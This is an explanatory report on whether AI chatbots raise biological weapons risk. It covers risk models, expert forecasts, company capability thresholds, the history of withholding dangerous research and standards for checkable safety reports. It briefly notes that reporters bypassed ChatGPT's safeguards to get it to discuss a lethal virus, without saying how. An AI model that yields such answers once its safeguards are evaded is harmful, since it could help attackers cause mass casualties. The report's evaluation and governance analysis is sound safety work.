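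He also had to estimate how long people would keep trying. He looked at past terrorist plots and, as a rough check, at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He settled on a rule that about half give up each time the effort doubles, so only about 16% of those who tried for one month would still be trying after six. An AI system that helped only people who had already worked for a year would therefore barely change the total.

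Righetti then supposed that a future AI system had passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it would raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and technology graduates who completed the whole procedure for making a virus within three months. It would also help such graduates write attack plans that a panel scored at 7 out of 9, which no team in RAND's trial achieved. He estimated that, without added safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The 90% ranges for the annual chance overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after.

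Active Site's 2025 trial did not find an effect of that size. Its chatbot group did slightly worse than the comparison group on tasks easier than the full procedure, and a gain of 10 points was barely consistent with its results.

### Working through the numbers

These are Righetti's central estimates for the first four inputs. Where there are two figures, the second applies if the AI system passes both tests.

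| Input | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and technology graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Could also manage the practical side | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

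(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculations treat it as the share who would succeed.)

Without AI help, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 graduates who could carry out an attack. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, one succeeds in releasing a virus about every 640 years. Adding the other two groups brings this to about one release every 120 years. Righetti assumes that one release in five starts an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%, close to his published 0.15%. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of that risk, even though the graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one.

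Changing the inputs one step at a time shows where the increase comes from.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success doubles and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and other people try | 1.1% |

Only the first increase follows directly from the imagined laboratory trial. The others rest on Righetti's judgement that a system this good would help other people too, and that better odds would tempt more people to try. Both assumptions are plausible, but they raise the estimated increase from threefold to sevenfold.

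The chance of an epidemic depends most on the share of people who would try, which no chatbot test can measure. Righetti's range for the number of graduates runs from 10 million to 40 million, a factor of four, while his range for how many would try spans a factor of 100. If the true rates of trying for all three groups were ten times his central estimates, the annual chance of an epidemic without any help from AI would be 1.6%, which is higher than his central estimate with AI's help.

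He estimated it largely by analogy. He thought about two people with relevant degrees in 30 years might have chosen a contagious agent, or roughly 0.01 per million a year. Publicly listed plots against American presidents gave about 0.1 per million. His figure for graduates, 0.03, lies between the two. Public records miss attempts that people abandoned or police kept quiet. Some specialists told him that the true number of Americans who set out to use one poison was more than 30 times the official count.

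Righetti's headline estimate of 2,000 deaths a year is lower than the 3,750 given by multiplying 0.15% by his central figure of 2.5 million deaths. He ran the model 100,000 times with different values for each input and reported the median result. A few runs produce enormous death tolls, which raise the average but hardly affect the median, so the average is probably higher than 2,000.

Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model and give their own estimates. Their median for the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, fairly close to his. But they had read his draft first, which probably drew their answers towards his. The specialists differed from him more on annual deaths. Their median rose from 5,000 to 7,000, while his estimate rose by 12,000. Some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

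### What forecasters expected, and what happened

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

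The participants also made conditional forecasts, which are estimates of the risk if another event happens first. The median expert thought the risk would be 1.5%, five times the baseline estimate, if an AI model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected a model to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The risk did not necessarily jump to 1.5% that month, because the experts may have pictured a model that passed the test after years of progress and was much better at everything else too. Parry and colleagues later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, after o3 had passed, and the median answer was still 0.3%, which supports this caution. They asked different people and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the comparison is rough.

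Three months later, 65 of these forecasters answered again after learning that chatbots had not significantly helped the novices in Active Site's trial. Nine raised their estimates of the risk, 26 lowered them and 30 kept them the same. The median fell to 0.2%. Participants in the first survey had underestimated how soon a model would pass a virology test, and those in the second had overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Someone who assumes that practical help keeps pace with test scores could easily make both mistakes.

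The conditional forecasts are also inconsistent with one another. The experts in the first survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. That is slightly lower than their estimate for a model that did well on a written test, although enabling non-experts to make a virus would be far more alarming. Conditional medians like these are better evidence that experts expect a substantial increase in risk than of how large it would be.

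In the scenario where half of non-experts could make a virus, experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with two kinds of safeguards in place, which would remove about 90% of the added risk. The first is a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The second is for AI companies to protect their most advanced models against misuse and not release them for download. The forecast assumes that governments and companies adopt these safeguards everywhere that matters.

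### Why companies act before they are sure

Companies can't wait for these estimates to become precise, so several have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe three such policies. OpenAI rates a model as "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic assigns safety levels based partly on a model's knowledge and capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" and has an early-warning alert that can trigger extra safeguards.

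A company tests a model before release and compares the results with its threshold. The tests can't show directly whether the model would help a novice make a real weapon, because nobody can responsibly ask novices to try. If the results leave serious doubt, the company may treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had no definitive evidence that the model had the relevant abilities but could not rule out that more testing would find them. OpenAI called its decision on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking a "precautionary approach". Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Google model to trigger the alert for chemical and biological risk.

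A company can reasonably apply safeguards to a model that it thinks has probably not crossed the threshold. Righetti valued the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion. If a company thought its model had a 5% chance of having reached that level, the expected harm would be about $5 billion a year. With the specialists' smaller increase of 2,000 deaths, the same 5% chance would give an expected harm of a little under $1 billion. Either figure could justify safeguards that prevented most of the harm, depending on how much useful research they blocked.

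For the same reason, a decision to add safeguards is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A company may be unable to rule out danger because the model did alarmingly well, because its tests were too crude to tell, or because it ran no tests. When three companies add safeguards, they have not necessarily confirmed the danger, although some did have evidence of risk. Anthropic's 2025 trial, for example, had found notable uplift in planning.

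Experts have not agreed on where to set the thresholds. Amazon and Anthropic used quite different standards in their planning trials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists uplift studies paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as future work.

### The sceptics and the international assessment

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), the review co-written by Sara Hooker that found the research immature, is one of the fullest early statements of the sceptical case. Peppin and her colleagues argued that finding information is usually an early stage of an attack, and they knew of no empirical study linking a chatbot's help at that stage to success at later ones. They called for analysis of the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities. They described biological harm from AI as "a future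 risk rather than an immediate threat" but thought dismissing it would be irresponsible.

Their advice on method has held up well. Righetti modelled the whole chain, and Active Site's trial tested the practical skills that earlier studies had left out. Their conclusion about the chatbots of the time was less secure, because it relied on trials too small to rule out a real effect. They also wrote that every study comparing chatbots with the internet had found a non-significant increase, although their own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

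Peppin and colleagues wanted more attention on specialised biological AI tools, which design or analyse molecules, and less on general chatbots. They thought the specialised tools were still unreliable and mainly useful to experts. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are now adding chat interfaces to such tools, though there is little research on how much this helps beginners. They cite a survey that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 tools. Tests of chatbots alone would miss any danger from combining chatbots with these tools.

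An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons as "limited and contested". Many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication. Bengio and colleagues went somewhat further in the 2026 edition, concluding that recent trials and benchmarks suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this. They also gave weight to experts who think the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stops most novices.

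That edition went to press before Active Site reported its results, so it could not include the largest laboratory trial. Bengio and colleagues were unsure whether existing tests overestimate or underestimate the danger. Studying real weapons work could break the law or violate a treaty. Governments classify much of what they know about state programmes, and companies withhold some results. Tests also usually cover one AI system at a time, while an attacker could use several.

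### When experts agree

Agreement among experts is good evidence if they reached the same view from separate information, but much weaker evidence if they read the same studies or learned from one another. Suppose the errors in 46 experts' estimates have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of the estimates is then about as reliable as the average from 4.6 independent experts (46 ÷ (1 + 45 × 0.2)). At a correlation of 0.5, it is about as reliable as the average from two independent experts.

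The field is small, and the same people appear repeatedly. Casagrande's company took part in three of the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues tabulated, and he later reviewed Righetti's model. Righetti is the second author of the forecasting survey, and he used its results to help choose his model's inputs. The model and the survey give broadly similar estimates, but they don't independently confirm each other. Peppin and colleagues are sceptics, yet they cite an estimate from earlier work by Righetti and Esvelt, who both take the danger seriously, that only 30,000 people have the necessary skills and materials.

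Interests can also bias whole groups. Biosecurity researchers may find it easier to attract funding when the danger looks serious, while several of the sceptical review's authors worked at Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that stricter rules could affect. Including reviewers who start from different positions partly addresses this. Righetti sought out some, including Kathleen Vogel, who has long argued that analysts overlook the practical skills that written instructions leave out. But he published the individual answers anonymously, so readers can't see whether she and the more worried reviewers came to agree.

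Agreement among forecasters is more informative when they disagreed at first and moved closer together after seeing a new result. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of the outbreak risk converged after the laboratory trial. Some of this convergence may have been conformity, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

Experts may also know things they can't share. To estimate the chance that a released virus would start an epidemic, Righetti gave little weight to his survey, in which the answers had split into two camps, and relied heavily on private conversations. He left out the details because they were sensitive and offered to show more to some decision-makers on request. Other readers can change his estimate in his online calculator to see how the result changes, but they can't check his reasons for it.

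## How biologists have handled findings too dangerous to publish

Biologists faced Righetti's decision about what to keep private well before chatbots could answer questions about pathogens. They have tried several ways of publishing a conclusion without the dangerous details behind it.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this problem its usual name, "information hazard", meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a guide to Bostrom's categories, gives the blueprint of a nuclear weapon as an example of a data hazard, in which specific details create the risk. In an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to potent ideas or data, even if they are already known.

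Drawing attention to public information can make it more dangerous. This is called an attention hazard, and it complicates the argument that a chatbot's answer is harmless because the information is already public. Suppose a library holds fifty methods, of which two would work. A newspaper that reported which two had alarmed an expert would help an attacker without printing any new method. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme.

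Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and a journal let them leave out its genetic sequence because there was no treatment. The omission made it harder for other laboratories to develop a treatment or discover that the report was wrong. When some of them obtained samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

The same could happen with a chatbot transcript. An information hazard involves true information, so a protocol that wouldn't work is not a data hazard, however frightening it looks. But if nobody publishes the protocol, fewer people can check whether it works.

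Withholding a result can also leave well-meaning people uninformed. In 2001 Australian scientists working on pest control published an unexpected finding that some experts thought should have stayed secret. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise do something similar without realising the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting research on new drugs.

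Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way most favours defenders over attackers. The best way depends partly on who the attackers are. A sophisticated state programme has probably already made any discovery that is easy to make, so publishing it does little harm. If the worry is a large number of unsophisticated people, many of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery alone. This is a reason to be cautious with chatbot transcripts even when they contain little that is new to experts.

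### The dispute over two influenza papers

In 2011 two research teams submitted papers to the journals Science and Nature on avian influenza's potential to cause a pandemic. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, whether publishing them would be safe.

The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 22 board members explained that they had agreed unanimously that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their explanation. One of them, David Relman, asked a newspaper to leave out similar details 14 years later.

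The recommendation wasn't binding. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority to control publication or require changes. The recommendation also depended on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. No such system existed yet, though the government said it was working on one.

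In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security, they read both the full papers and the redacted versions. They concluded that redaction was not viable in this case. Nobody had settled who would qualify to see the details, who would run the system for sharing them, or how to send sensitive material to laboratories worldwide and keep it confidential. The experiments also used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out much of what was missing. The group preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

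The board met again in March to consider revised versions of the two papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish one paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the second after further corrections. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that they could help health officials monitor wild viruses, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought the second paper was "immediately and directly enabling" and that its benefits would take longer to come.

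All 18 voting members could read the full text and question the scientists who wrote it, and they still disagreed about whether it would help someone cause harm. The reviewers of the 2026 transcripts had less information. So neither a company's assurance that its own biologists found a conversation harmless nor one expert's alarm should settle whether the conversation is dangerous.

In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns gave a more practical explanation for the reversal. He said there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and "no agency was willing to take it on". The board's findings also called for such a mechanism, so his account is compatible with the official one. But it suggests that the papers came out in full partly because nobody would take responsibility for sharing the redacted material. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*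 traces the difficulty to a 1985 policy under which the US government could only classify basic research or leave it open. Classifying these papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in the open.

The government accepted the board's new advice in April, and Nature published its paper in May. Outsiders could read the board's reasons but not fully check them, because the board had also considered unpublished data on the virus and a classified security briefing.

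*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists several other cases in which editors or advisers considered the danger of a paper and eventually favoured publication. This record probably makes biologists look less cautious than they are, because findings that researchers quietly abandon never become disputes. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising result.

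### A fix before publication

In October 2025, Science published a paper that, unlike the influenza papers, had a custodian. It concerned the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Working on computers, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them.

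The researchers borrowed the computer security practice of keeping a flaw confidential until there is a fix. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they took the problem to the leaders of two DNA suppliers, then formed a larger team that included makers of screening software. One member, Jake Beal, asked whom they could safely tell. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included.

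Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with these partners. The team delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the fixes. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The tools still missed some of these sequences, which is one reason to withhold some of the data even after suppliers had adopted the fixes.

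Government agencies and biosecurity organisations disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on tiered access, giving sensitive material only to vetted people, with more detail for those with greater need. Anyone can read the paper, but the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the sensitive data and code, sorted by hazard. Researchers who request them must state their identity, affiliation and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

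This arrangement answers most of the questions that the Geneva meeting could not. The 2025 team had an easier problem, because it could take its time and had already warned the companies that needed to act, whereas WHO's advisers wanted to get urgent information to laboratories in many countries. Microsoft says that, as far as it knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

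IBBIS is not a completely independent custodian, since one of its staff helped write the paper and Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The endowment is a financial tie, but it should make IBBIS less dependent on Microsoft's continued goodwill than an annual grant would.

### What people withheld in 2026

The transcripts published the following year had no such custodian. Relman and Esvelt both withheld details they considered dangerous, and Relman said he feared inspiring an attack. The New York Times reported that its reporters had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got it to discuss a lethal virus, but the newspaper did not name the virus or explain how they had bypassed the safeguards.

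Other omissions, such as the name of Relman's chatbot and the identity of the Midwestern scientist, had little to do with information hazards. Both are understandable, but details missing from such an article weren't necessarily too dangerous to print. A company's contract can keep a product's name out of the news even if publishing it would put pressure on the company to fix the problem.

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic withheld identities to protect the scientists involved. It said it was also withholding the specific biological agents and research techniques, but the case studies name several viruses and describe the aims of the research. Anthropic may have meant exact strains and laboratory methods, but the report still gives more detail than its introduction suggests.

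The arrangements differ most in how many people outside the original group could examine the evidence.

| Case | Who decided what to withhold | Who could check the full material | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza papers, under the first recommendation | The researchers and journals, advised by a government board | The board and the experts WHO invited; later, in theory, vetted researchers | Methods and details needed to repeat the experiments |
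| 2025 paper on DNA screening | The researchers and Science, after consulting agencies and biosecurity groups | Researchers whom the IBBIS committee approves | Sensitive data and code, unless they apply successfully |
| 2026 newspaper transcripts | The scientists and the newspaper | Journalists and seven reviewers, but only for the conversations that the scientists shared | Most of the text, the pathogens and, in Relman's case, the chatbot's name |
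| Anthropic's five cases | Anthropic | Anthropic, which passed some findings to authorities and other companies | The conversations and the users' identities, institutions and countries |

The influenza board also published its vote and the dissenters' reasons, so readers could see how contested the judgement was without learning anything dangerous. The newspaper gave no tally of its seven reviewers' opinions. Anthropic's readers had the least basis for judging its claims, because the same company collected the evidence, interpreted it and chose what to publish.

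### The case for wider disclosure

Disclosure lets other people correct mistakes, as they did with the supposedly untreatable toxin, and puts pressure on companies. The scientists who spoke to The New York Times worried that articles could give attackers a road map, but they hoped that public scrutiny would make companies improve their products. A company can fix a problem that is reported privately, but it can also ignore the report.

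Another argument for publishing is that keeping a transcript secret does little to stop an attacker, and mainly deprives the public of evidence, if the chatbot will give the same answer to anyone who asks. This argument is strong when an ordinary question is enough to get the answer, but weaker when it took an expert to know what to ask, because the published transcript would show everyone the expert's questions.

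Late attempts at secrecy can backfire too. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to release something draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts consider dangerous. Reporting that a transcript is too frightening to print carries some of this risk.

### The case for stricter limits

A custodian who withholds details can release them later, but nobody can take back a published protocol. In *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, Millett (2024) argues against announcing a weakness in DNA screening before there is a fix. In computer security, people who report a flaw often set a deadline and publish whether or not the maker has fixed it. One US agency may publish after as little as 45 days. Millett, who works at IBBIS, thinks such deadlines could be inappropriate in biology because a fix may take much longer or may never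 exist.

He also points to the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can do something the rest would regret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people each discover the same dangerous fact, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If everyone had a veto instead, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless fact dangerous, there would be the same 64% chance that someone blocked it. A majority vote would make both mistakes much rarer, as long as the voters didn't all make the same error.

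The comparison with computer security has another weakness, especially for chatbots. Once DNA suppliers had updated their software, a description of the old flaw was much less useful to an attacker. But if a company stops its chatbot from giving a dangerous answer, a published copy of that answer is still just as useful, and might become more useful because the chatbot no longer provides it. A fix is therefore a good reason to publish that a safeguard failed, but not to publish the dangerous answer.

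Withholding the most important details may also protect less than it used to. The Geneva group thought knowledgeable scientists could fill the gaps in a redacted paper, and a capable chatbot might help less knowledgeable people do the same. That would be a reason to remove more from the public version, which makes it more important that somebody independent can see what was removed.

Proposals for managing this kind of access are becoming more common. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that institutions and journals review risky papers before submission, and that secure platforms record who has used sensitive data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 plan from the nonprofit NTI to control access to biological AI tools according to their risk. However, there appears to be no equivalent of IBBIS where a scientist could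 deposit an alarming chatbot conversation for other experts to examine.

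## What a checkable report should contain

Even without a custodian, a scientist with an alarming chatbot conversation could publish enough about it for readers to judge how seriously to take it. Readers mostly need to know how the scientist ran the test, and little of that is dangerous to print.

### What is safe to publish

| What to publish | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version and settings, and the date | Whether the answer is authentic, and where to look for the same behaviour |
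| Whether safeguards were on | Whether an ordinary user could have got the answer |
| How many times the tester tried, and how they chose the examples | Whether the answer is typical |
| The tester's expertise | Whether someone less skilled could have got as far |
| The graders' expertise and interests | How far to trust their view that the answer is correct and complete |
| The scoring scale, and the reader it assumes | What a score means, and for whom the answer is usable |
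| How much the graders disagreed | How firm the verdict is |
| What people found with search alone | Whether the answer adds to the baseline |
| The developer's reply | Whether the company disputes the text or only its importance |

The following invented report includes all of these details. In March, a virologist asked version 4.1 of a public chatbot 20 questions about a production protocol, once each, with safeguards on. The chatbot refused six and answered 14. Three specialists with no ties to the company scored all 14 answers from 0 to 10 for how far a biology graduate could get with them. The average was 5, but one specialist scored every answer below 3 because of a missing step. Five graduates who answered the same questions using only a search engine averaged 4. The company replied that its next version refuses 12 of the 20 questions.

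That paragraph names no pathogen and reveals none of the protocol. It is also less frightening than an excerpt would be, because readers can see that the answers were only slightly better than what graduates found on their own and that the specialists disagreed about them.

"ChatGPT" or "Claude" is too vague a description of what someone tested. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is the plan for a group that compares biological tests from China, Europe and the United States. It notes that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that testers don't always report the setting. It also separates tests of what a model can do from tests of its safeguards, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

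Naming the model is occasionally a risk in itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts test results into those suitable for the public, for trusted experts, and for almost nobody beyond the developer and the relevant government agencies. Its advice on names is inconsistent, since one passage recommends naming a model that is already public and another recommends withholding the name if the model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the risk. A reasonable compromise is to tell the company first and publish the name once it has fixed the problem or a set time has passed. The forum gives 12 months as an example of such a period for vulnerability details, which are much more sensitive than a name.

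The forum also reports that some experts want companies to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the evidence for it should contain little that could help an attacker. The same applies when a company calls a transcript harmless. Google, for example, could have said how many items in Esvelt's conversations its biologists traced to a public source, and how long that took, without listing the sources.

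### The STREAM standard

Similar questions apply to companies' own safety documents. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria in six groups. They first consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | An example of what the company has to disclose |
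|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | Whether the graders knew who or what had written each answer |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | Which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | The margin of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How many experts took the test, and how much time they had |
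| Interpretation | What results would have changed the company's conclusion |

A company gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. When people grade the answers, for example, the company gets half a point if it describes the grading instructions and discloses whether the grading was blind. For the full point, it also has to give the number of graders per answer and explain how they settled disagreements.

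The information has to be in the company's own report, even if it is available elsewhere, so that readers don't have to gather it themselves. Under a simple form of tiered access, a company can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. They also say that the standard covers only the quality of the reporting. A company could get full marks for a candid account of a badly designed test or a dangerous model.

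### How company reports measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the standard's 28 are alternatives, such as the ones for human and automated grading. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23, and none met any of the other seven.

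The figure of 16 is flattering because it combines the best parts of all three reports. On its best single test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. None of the three companies provided an example question from a benchmark, a full account of how it got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

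Some of the omissions could have misled readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that only required picking one correct answer from a list. The equal scores suggest no progress, but on SecureBio's harder version, which requires picking every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

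Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and possibly level with them on the other three. That comparison is imperfect too, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were scoring companies against their own standard. To reduce the risk of bias, they had two people assess most of the tests separately and invited the companies to object. The reports predate the standard, and the authors chose them because they were among the most detailed available. There appears to be no published scoring of more recent reports, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving.

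STREAM doesn't fully cover uplift trials or red-teaming, which includes most of the 2026 transcripts. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift trials and offer provisional advice, such as explaining how the researchers defined a novice. Many interviewees thought planning an attack on paper was a highly dubious substitute for a realistic one, which is a reason to report exactly what participants did as well as their scores.

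*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, covers a wider range of tests. It recommends that testers disclose conflicts of interest and give a confidence interval for almost every result. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 may be no better.

### A blind comparison with search

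Even if a report fully describes its method, readers can't tell whether a withheld answer is better than what someone could find with a search engine. Specialists could check by grading both under confidentiality, without knowing which was which.

Suppose a scientist claims that a chatbot gave usable answers to 20 questions about producing a pathogen. An independent organisation stores the answers on a secure computer and asks 20 vetted biology graduates to research one question each, using search alone, and write a dossier on it. This creates 20 more sensitive documents. Harmless stand-in questions would be safer but would give weaker evidence about the original claim.

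An editor puts all 40 documents into the same format. Six graders sign confidentiality agreements and separately score every document from 0 to 10 for how far a biology graduate could get with it. Each grader needs 20 hours, at half an hour per document. The organisation publishes only summary scores. The following results are invented to illustrate how those scores would affect the scientist's claim.

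| Result | Chatbot average | Search average | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | 6.5 | 4.0 | Strengthens it, because the answers add to the baseline |
| Both good | 6.5 | 6.3 | Weakens it, because search produced similar material |
| Both poor | 2.5 | 2.3 | Weakens it, because neither would get a graduate far |
| Graders split | 6.5 | 4.0 | Leaves it open, because three graders found a gap of five points and three found none |

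If the scores within each group typically differ from that group's average by about two points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.3 points on either side of the measured gap. With a measured gap of 2.5 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.8 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A measured gap of 0.2 points would make a true chatbot advantage of more than 1.5 points unlikely, but a smaller one would still be possible.

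The second result would weaken the claim about the chatbot, but it would not be reassuring, because it would mean that a graduate could find usable material unaided. The fourth result has the same averages as the first, so publishing only averages would hide the disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues warn that settling such disputes by majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent. The organisation could instead publish each grader's average and a general account of the reasons, as the influenza board did with its 12-to-6 vote.

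Because one critical error can ruin an otherwise good document, the organisation should also count the documents with no critical errors. Suppose the graders find six among the chatbot's answers and one among the dossiers. If the source made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the chatbot would happen about 5% of the time.

The comparison is unfair if the scientist picked the best 20 answers out of 400 and the graduates submitted their first attempts. Graders may also recognise a chatbot's style. The organisation can check this by asking them to guess the source of every document, which gives 240 guesses. About 120 should be right by chance, and if 200 are right, the grading was not really blind. The editor might make the documents harder to tell apart by rewriting them, but could also correct or introduce mistakes.

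Even a clear gap would show only that the chatbot's documents were better. If a virologist had asked the questions, it would take an uplift trial to find out whether a graduate could have got the same answers.

### Proving that a transcript hasn't changed

A scientist who withholds a transcript can use a cryptographic hash function to prove later that nobody has altered it. The function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a widely used function, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces 64 characters that begin ef537f25. Unless someone finds a serious weakness in the function, nobody can realistically reconstruct a long file from its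 hash or produce a different file with the same hash.

The scientist calculates the transcript's hash and prints it in the article. A year later, a reviewer receives the transcript and repeats the calculation. If the hashes match, the reviewer has the same file that the scientist had when the article came out. Both must use the original file, since even saving it in another format would change the hash.

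A short or predictable text needs extra protection. If the file contained only the name of a pathogen, anyone could hash a few hundred names and see which one matched. The scientist can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and keeping that string secret too.

The scientist should include every conversation from the test, even refusals and failures, and publish the total. A reviewer can then confirm that the scientist didn't later drop the unhelpful ones, but can't use the hash to detect conversations left out from the start.

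A hash can't prove that a chatbot wrote the text, because a forger could invent a conversation and calculate its hash. To prove that, the chatbot's company would have to find the conversation in its logs, or an independent witness would have to watch the test. A hash also can't show whether the answer is correct, since a sourdough recipe that kills the starter in boiling water would still have a valid hash.

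### Who can check now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the public body best placed to examine a withheld transcript, because it already tests models privately and has checked some of the models' procedures in a wet lab. But AISI thinks the science is too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. It could judge whether a particular answer was correct with much more confidence than it could judge whether a whole model was safe.

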